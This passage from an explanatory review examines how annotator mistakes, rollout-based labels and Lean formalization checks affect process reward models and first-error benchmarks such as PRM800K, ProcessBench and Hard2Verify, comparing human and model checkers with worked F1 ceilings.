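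The Lean statement may also differ from the original claim. For example, a solution to x² + x = 0 might divide by x without ruling out x = 0. If the translation adds the assumption that x is not 0, Lean will verify the translated step even though the original step is invalid.

FaithSieve has a language model compare each Lean statement with the original claim before using the result. Two experts tested this check on 135 statements. It accepted 105 of the 115 faithful translations, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Some of those 13 added assumptions, some weakened the conclusion, and some were trivially true whatever the solution contained.

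Even an imperfect check is much better than none. On 350 proofs of olympiad-style problems, the full system, with GPT-5.4 as its language model, labeled 81.4% correctly. When Wang and colleagues relaxed or removed the check, that fell to 70.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 72.3% when it read each proof without Lean or the rest of the system, so unreliable formal evidence seems to be worse than no formal evidence.

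The improvement from 72.3% to 81.4% came from rejecting fewer sound proofs. GPT-5.4 alone wrongly rejected 33 of the 153 sound proofs, while the full system rejected 14. Each passed 8 of the 197 flawed proofs. On 200 university-level proofs, false alarms also fell, but the number of flawed proofs passed rose from 4 to 6 out of 70. So far, this kind of formal checking looks more useful for settling suspected errors than for finding overlooked ones.

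The comparison again relies on human labels, here from mathematics PhD students. The system rejected 14 olympiad proofs that the students had labeled sound. An expert could check those proofs for errors the students missed.

A system can also make mistakes when it reports its findings. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean and language models to check proofs in statistics papers. A separate fact-checking stage found between 14 and 23 problems in the first draft of each of five reports. The serious ones were statements that the system's records didn't support, such as a suggested correction that appeared in none of the reviews. Many of the others were wrong line numbers. A first-error label with the wrong line number is wrong even if the system has correctly identified the mistake.

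## What label mistakes do to reward models and benchmark scores

When an annotator marks the wrong step and nobody notices, the number of mislabeled steps depends on how the project turns marks into labels. Uesato and colleagues count the marked step and all later ones as incorrect, so a mark that is d steps too early or too late mislabels d steps. Their solutions average 6.3 steps, which means a mark two steps off mislabels about a third of a typical solution.

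PRM800K has no labels after the first error, so marking that error too early has a different effect from marking it too late. The table shows what happens to a ten-step solution, s₀ to s₉, whose first error is s₅.

| The annotator marks | Convention of Uesato and colleagues | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| s₃ (too early) | s₃ and s₄ wrongly labelled incorrect | s₃ wrongly labelled incorrect; s₄ and s₅ get no label |
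| s₇ (too late) | s₅ and s₆ wrongly labelled correct | s₅, and s₆ if it relies on s₅, wrongly labelled correct |
| "none" | s₅ to s₉ wrongly labelled correct | s₅, and any later step that relies on it, wrongly labelled correct |

Marking the first error too early does more harm in PRM800K than one wrong label might seem to. Each flawed solution supplies only one negative label, so an early mark puts that label on a sound step and leaves the real error unlabeled. PRM800K has about eleven labels per solution. If annotators marked one flawed solution in ten too early, about 99% of the step labels would still be right, but a tenth of the negative labels would be false.

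Marking the first error too late trains the reward model to treat the real error as a good step. In the 20! example from the first section, an annotator might mark s₁₄ instead of s₂. This would add one wrong label to PRM800K, on s₂, because s₃ to s₁₃ are true. It would produce twelve wrong labels under the convention of Uesato and colleagues, which counts every step after an error as wrong.

### From step labels to a solution's score

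A reward model usually learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

where y is the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and r is the model's score for the step. If annotators label a certain kind of step correct 60% of the time, the average loss on those steps is lowest when r is 0.6. The model therefore learns how often annotators approve of such a step, whether or not they are right.

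Label mistakes that are equally likely on every step do limited damage. If annotators flip 5% of labels at random, an ideal model gives correct steps a score of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.05. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, so a correct ten-step solution gets 0.60 and one with a single error gets 0.03. Both scores are less certain than they should be, but the correct solution still scores much higher.

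If annotators repeatedly make the same mistake on the same kind of step, the reward model can rank a flawed solution above a sound one. Suppose annotators usually overlook a missing case, so the model scores such a step 0.6, and often reject an unusual but valid method, so it scores that step 0.5. If each solution has nine other steps that score 0.98 each, multiplying the step scores gives 0.50 for the solution with the missing case and 0.42 for the sound one. A program that picks the highest score would choose the flawed solution. More labels from the same annotators would reinforce these two step scores without correcting them.

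### Choosing which solutions to label

Lightman and colleagues wanted labels that would correct their reward model's mistakes, so for labeling they mostly chose "convincing wrong-answer solutions". These are solutions that the current best reward model scores highly but whose final answer doesn't match the reference. Unless the reference comparison is wrong, the model must have scored at least one step incorrectly. As labels came in, the researchers retrained the model and used it to choose the next solutions.

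Solutions chosen because their errors fool a reward model are unusually hard to annotate, since an error that looks sound to a model trained on human labels may also look sound to a person. If an annotator misses the error and marks a later step as the first wrong one, the label confirms the mistake the researchers hoped to correct. An annotator's accuracy on ordinary solutions could therefore overstate their accuracy on these.

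Lightman and colleagues estimate that selecting convincing solutions makes labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. They couldn't afford to test this with people, so they used their large reward model to label the solutions. A small model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for training, 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. The gain would be smaller with human labels if people make more mistakes on convincing solutions than on random ones. The researchers also tried retraining the small model during selection, but this was unstable and did not improve the results.

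Uesato and colleagues chose hard problems but picked three solutions to each at random rather than selecting convincing ones, so many of the errors may have been obvious.

### Labels from continuations

Instead of using human labels, researchers can have a language model continue a solution many times from a given step and count how often these continuations, called rollouts, reach the reference answer. "Soft estimation" labels the step with the share of rollouts that succeed, while "hard estimation" labels it correct if at least one succeeds.

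Rollouts measure whether a model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. In the 20! example, a model that continues from s₂ might correct the false factorisation 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ and finish with 40,000. Hard estimation would then label s₂ correct. A sound step can also be labelled incorrect if the problem is so hard that every rollout fails later.

Taking more rollouts reduces one of these mistakes and increases the other. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 20% of the time from one wrong step, and 10% of the time from one sound step in a hard problem.

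| Rollouts per step | Wrong step labelled correct | Sound step labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83% | 43% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 3% |

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard-estimation labels with human labels from PRM800K. The two matched on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the rollouts. Even a general model with 32 billion parameters matched only 63.1% of the human labels, less than the 66.5% for a mathematical model with 1.5 billion. Some mismatches probably arose because PRM800K's labelling rule let labellers reject a correct step that was hard to check, even though a rollout from that step could still reach the right answer.

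### Human and automatic labels compared

ProcessBench provides a common test for reward models trained on different labels. Zheng and colleagues score a model by its F1,

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the labelled first error exactly, and b is the share of clean solutions it passes. This is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, usually multiplied by 100. A model that always answers "none" has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0 although its average accuracy is 50%. The usual F1 in statistics combines precision and recall instead, so the two aren't interchangeable.

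In 2024, Zheng and colleagues reported average F1 scores for two reward models: 56.5 for one they trained on the human labels in PRM800K, and 31.5 for Math-Shepherd, which was trained on rollout labels. The gap overstates the value of human labels, because the two reward models were built on different language models.

In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) removed that difference by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on three datasets. One was their own Epic50k, which has 50,000 labels from an improved rollout method. That method counts a step as correct only if the chance of success after it is more than half the chance from the start of the problem. The first three rows of the table give their results, and the other four are for reward models based on the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from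 Zheng and colleagues and from Xie and colleagues.

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B: PRM800K (human) | 34.0 | 55.3 | 34.2 | 41.0 | 41.1 |
| 1.5B: Epic50k (improved rollouts) | 55.6 | 36.1 | 20.2 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| 1.5B: Math-Shepherd (rollouts) | 48.9 | 34.1 | 9.8 | 13.7 | 26.6 |
| 7B: PRM800K (human) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
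| 7B: rollouts | 48.7 | 32.5 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 30.4 |
| 7B: rollouts with noise correction | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 57.4 |
| 7B: the Qwen team's filtered labels | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

At both model sizes, training on human labels gave clearly better average results than training on labels from uncorrected rollouts. The advantage was largest on olympiad problems, where rollouts from sound steps often fail and correct answers often follow wrong steps. On grade-school problems, the small model did better with either kind of automatic label than with human labels.

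Xie and colleagues closed the average gap by correcting the rollout labels in two stages. First, they used a language model to check whether each successful rollout had succeeded by repairing the step in question. If so, they stopped counting the rollout in that step's favour. This raised the average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. Then they trained a reward model and had it rescore its own training steps. They replaced the label with the model's score wherever the two differed by more than a set threshold, and repeated the process. That raised the average to 57.4, slightly above the result with human labels, though the model trained on human labels still scored higher on both olympiad subsets.

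The second stage could also overwrite a correct label with a confident mistake. Xie and colleagues argue that after the first stage, strong disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label. With human labels, it would be safer to send the disputed steps back to an annotator.

The last row shows a 2025 reward model by Alibaba's Qwen team, which combined rollout labels with an additional filter. Xie and colleagues list it as trained on 1.5 million samples, while their own model was trained on 128,000 solutions, so the filter may not explain all of the Qwen model's lead.

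The other substitute for an annotator is a language model that judges the steps directly, without needing a reference answer. Some models were already good at this in 2024. On ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues measured an F1 of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, both above the reward model trained on PRM800K. These are general models that can reason at length before answering, while the reward model is cheaper to run. Still, the scores suggest that a strong model's judgements could replace many human labels.

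### Whether human labels are worth paying for

Human labels add little when a reward model is used only to choose the right answer. Sun and colleagues used their three small reward models to pick from 128 candidate solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. With solutions from Gemma2-9B, the model trained on PRM800K's human labels picked correctly 62.2% of the time, compared with 61.8% for Epic50k and 55.8% for Math-Shepherd. With solutions from two smaller models, Epic50k did slightly better than PRM800K. The Epic50k labels took four graphics processors about 260 hours to produce.

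Song, Su and colleagues (2025) also found in *PRMBENCH* that how well a reward model chooses answers is a poor measure of how well it judges steps. Math-Shepherd scored below 50 on their test of step errors, which is worse than random guessing, but it chose correct answers slightly more often than a Qwen reward model that scored 65.5 on the same test. Across seven reward models, the ranking on step errors was essentially unrelated to the ranking on choosing answers.

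The benefit of human labels was also small in the grade-school experiment by Uesato and colleagues. They trained a reward model on final answers, then trained it further on human step labels. When they used the model to choose among solutions, the further training reduced the rate of wrong final answers from 14.8% to 14.1% and the rate of reasoning errors behind correct answers from 4.4% to 3.5%. The second drop is small compared with how much annotators disagreed about what counted as an error. Even when the model was trained only on final answers, its predictions matched the human step labels better than the final-answer labels it was trained on.

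The case for human labels is stronger on harder problems. Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models on 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams. The model trained on human step labels chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, and the model trained on final answers did so 63.8% of the time. The training sets differed in size and selection, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

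Rollouts also need a reference answer, which a proof usually doesn't have. A model can judge a proof directly, but if it overlooks certain errors, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to overlook them too. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors less often in its own proofs than in proofs by two other models. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so their errors may simply have been harder to find.

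Paying people to label training data in bulk no longer looks worthwhile for problems with checkable answers. Expert time is better spent on proofs, steps where automatic methods disagree, and the test sets used to check those methods. Xie and colleagues, for example, could measure their corrections only because PRM800K and ProcessBench have human labels.

Experts could also confirm errors that a model proposes, but Nie and colleagues' system aims only to find at least one serious error in each flawed solution, and that error may not be the first.

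### The highest score a perfect checker can get

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key lower the score of a checker that is always right. If 10% of flawed solutions have the wrong step number in the key, a perfect checker gets a = 0.9 and b = 1, so its F1 is 1.8/1.9 = 0.947. More generally, if a share f of the flawed solutions have the wrong step and a share c of the solutions labelled "none" contain a missed error, the ceiling is

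2(1 − f)(1 − c) / (2 − f − c)

| Wrong step in flawed solutions (f) | Missed error in "clean" solutions (c) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.974 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.947 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.889 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.900 |
| 10% | 36% | 0.749 |

The last row uses the more pessimistic Omni-MATH estimate from the section on missed errors. With that many missed errors, a perfect checker would score lower on this subset than o1-mini did in 2024.

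Ambiguous solutions have the same effect as wrong labels. If two steps are equally defensible in 20% of flawed solutions and the answer key accepts only one, a perfect checker that picks between them at random will be marked wrong on half of those solutions, and its maximum expected score is again 0.947.

A model can exceed the ceiling by making the same mistakes as the annotators, so a higher score near the top of the scale may mean that the model repeats more of those mistakes rather than that it finds the first wrong step more accurately.

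### Model scores on first errors

Hard2Verify is much harder for models than ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues found that the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The best model they tested, GPT-5, scored 69.7 when asked to name the first error. When they asked it to judge every step and took the first one it rejected, it scored 75.7.

Pandit and colleagues say a score of 37.3 is well below random guessing, which they put at 50. That baseline suits a yes-or-no question but not the task of finding the first wrong step. A guesser that answers "none" half the time and otherwise picks one of about nine steps would find only 5% or 6% of first errors, which gives an F1 of about 10.

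The table compares GPT-5's results with 2026 results from Wang and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4 on proofs written by GPT-4o. They published accuracy rather than F1, so the figures with an asterisk are calculated from their counts.

| Solutions | Checker | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5, asked for the first error | 69.7 |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5, asked about every step | 75.7 |
| Olympiad-style proofs | GPT-5.4 | 72.6* |
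| Olympiad-style proofs | FaithSieve, using GPT-5.4 and Lean | 81.6* |
| University-level proofs | GPT-5.4 | 69.7* |
| University-level proofs | FaithSieve, using GPT-5.4 and Lean | 79.0* |

These scores don't show whether GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-5, because the solutions and labelling rules differ. Other 2026 models did no better than GPT-5.4 on the olympiad-style proofs. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right label for 72.3% of them, Opus 4.6 for 71.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 70.9%.

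Barkallah and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the steps that annotators had marked wrong in Hard2Verify. Finding these steps is easier than finding the first wrong one, because Hard2Verify also counts later steps that rely on a mistake as wrong. If steps 4 to 9 are all wrong, a checker that marks only steps 5 to 9 finds five of the six but misses the first error.

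*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also shows how much a score falls when the checker has to identify the error. GPT-5.5 passed 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones, for an F1 of 76.0. When a rejection counted only if its explanation and error location agreed with the experts', the share of invalid proofs rejected fell to 55.1% and the F1 to 64.9. About a quarter of the original rejections of invalid proofs failed this test. A model judged the agreement, so some of those failures may be mistaken.

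### Whether the models or the labels are at fault

Model errors probably account for most of the remaining gap on Hard2Verify. If GPT-5 were a perfect checker, its score of 69.7 would mean that the labels marked the wrong step in 47% of flawed solutions. Changing only the question, not the labels, raised GPT-5's score by six points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by ten. No plausible number of bad labels could explain how weaker models fail. Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply that it passed about 98% of clean solutions but located the first error in only about 1% of flawed ones.

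Pandit and colleagues also looked at cases where a fairly strong open model, Seed-OSS-36B, disagreed with the annotators. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for a single input. Seed-OSS accepted the step, while an annotator noted that the equality held "only at one point". In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a branch of a case analysis, and again only the annotators caught the error. The annotators were right in both examples, but disagreements with a stronger model would be a better test of the labels.

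On ProcessBench, label errors could explain much more of the gap between a model's score and a perfect one. On the Omni-MATH subset, o1-mini scored 82.4. A perfect checker would score no higher if 30% of the flawed solutions were mislabeled, and about 27% of the labels for those solutions had the support of only three of five annotators. Many of these majority labels are surely right, so this doesn't show that o1-mini was perfect, but it does make small differences between models near this level hard to interpret.

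Most of the remaining errors in Wang and colleagues' results are also about which step is the first wrong one, where people disagree most. FaithSieve mislabeled 65 of the 350 olympiad-style proofs. In 43 of those, it correctly rejected the proof but named a different step from the annotators. If the annotators had marked the wrong step, or one of two defensible steps, in a tenth of the 197 flawed proofs, that could explain up to 20 of the 43.

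Some disagreements between GPT-5.4 and the annotators may come from their different instructions. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "material proof break" and to consider whether a doubtful step was recoverable. Their prompt for GPT-5.4 was stricter and counted any "unjustified claim" as an error. GPT-5.4 may therefore sometimes have been following its instructions correctly when it rejected proofs that the annotators considered sound.

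### People and models on the same task

Song and colleagues directly compared how well people and models judge steps. People scored 83.8, and the best models, o1-mini and an early Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, each scored 68.8. The score combines accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing would score 50.

The 15-point gap is weak evidence about finding first errors today. Participants judged every step, and redundant steps counted as faults along with false ones. GPT-4o had inserted most of the errors into correct solutions, and people may notice such errors more easily than those a model makes naturally. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent qualifications judged 450 solutions between them, while most models judged all 6,216. The models are also several generations old.

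In the Durham-led physics project, people and newer models looked for the first error in the same solutions. But both sets of labels helped determine the final answer key, so the key isn't an independent test of either.

ProcessBench allows a rough comparison on identical solutions, because its voting figures show how often individual experts matched the final label. All of the first three annotators matched it when they were unanimous, two did when a fourth was needed, and one or two did when a fifth was needed (1.5 on average if the votes came in random order). Applying the F1 formula to these rates gives an estimated score for a single expert.

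| Subset | Expert matches label, flawed | Expert matches label, clean | Expert F1 (estimated) | o1-mini F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87% | 99% | 92.4 | 93.2 |
| MATH | 84% | 97% | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 80% | 94% | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 78% | 92% | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| Average | | | 88.4 | 87.9 |

By this estimate, o1-mini, a 2024 model, matched the panel's labels about as often as one of the panel's doctoral-level experts did. The comparison favours the experts because their votes helped set the final labels, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which the experts couldn't agree. The experts also had reference solutions, while o1-mini was given only the problem and the solution to check.
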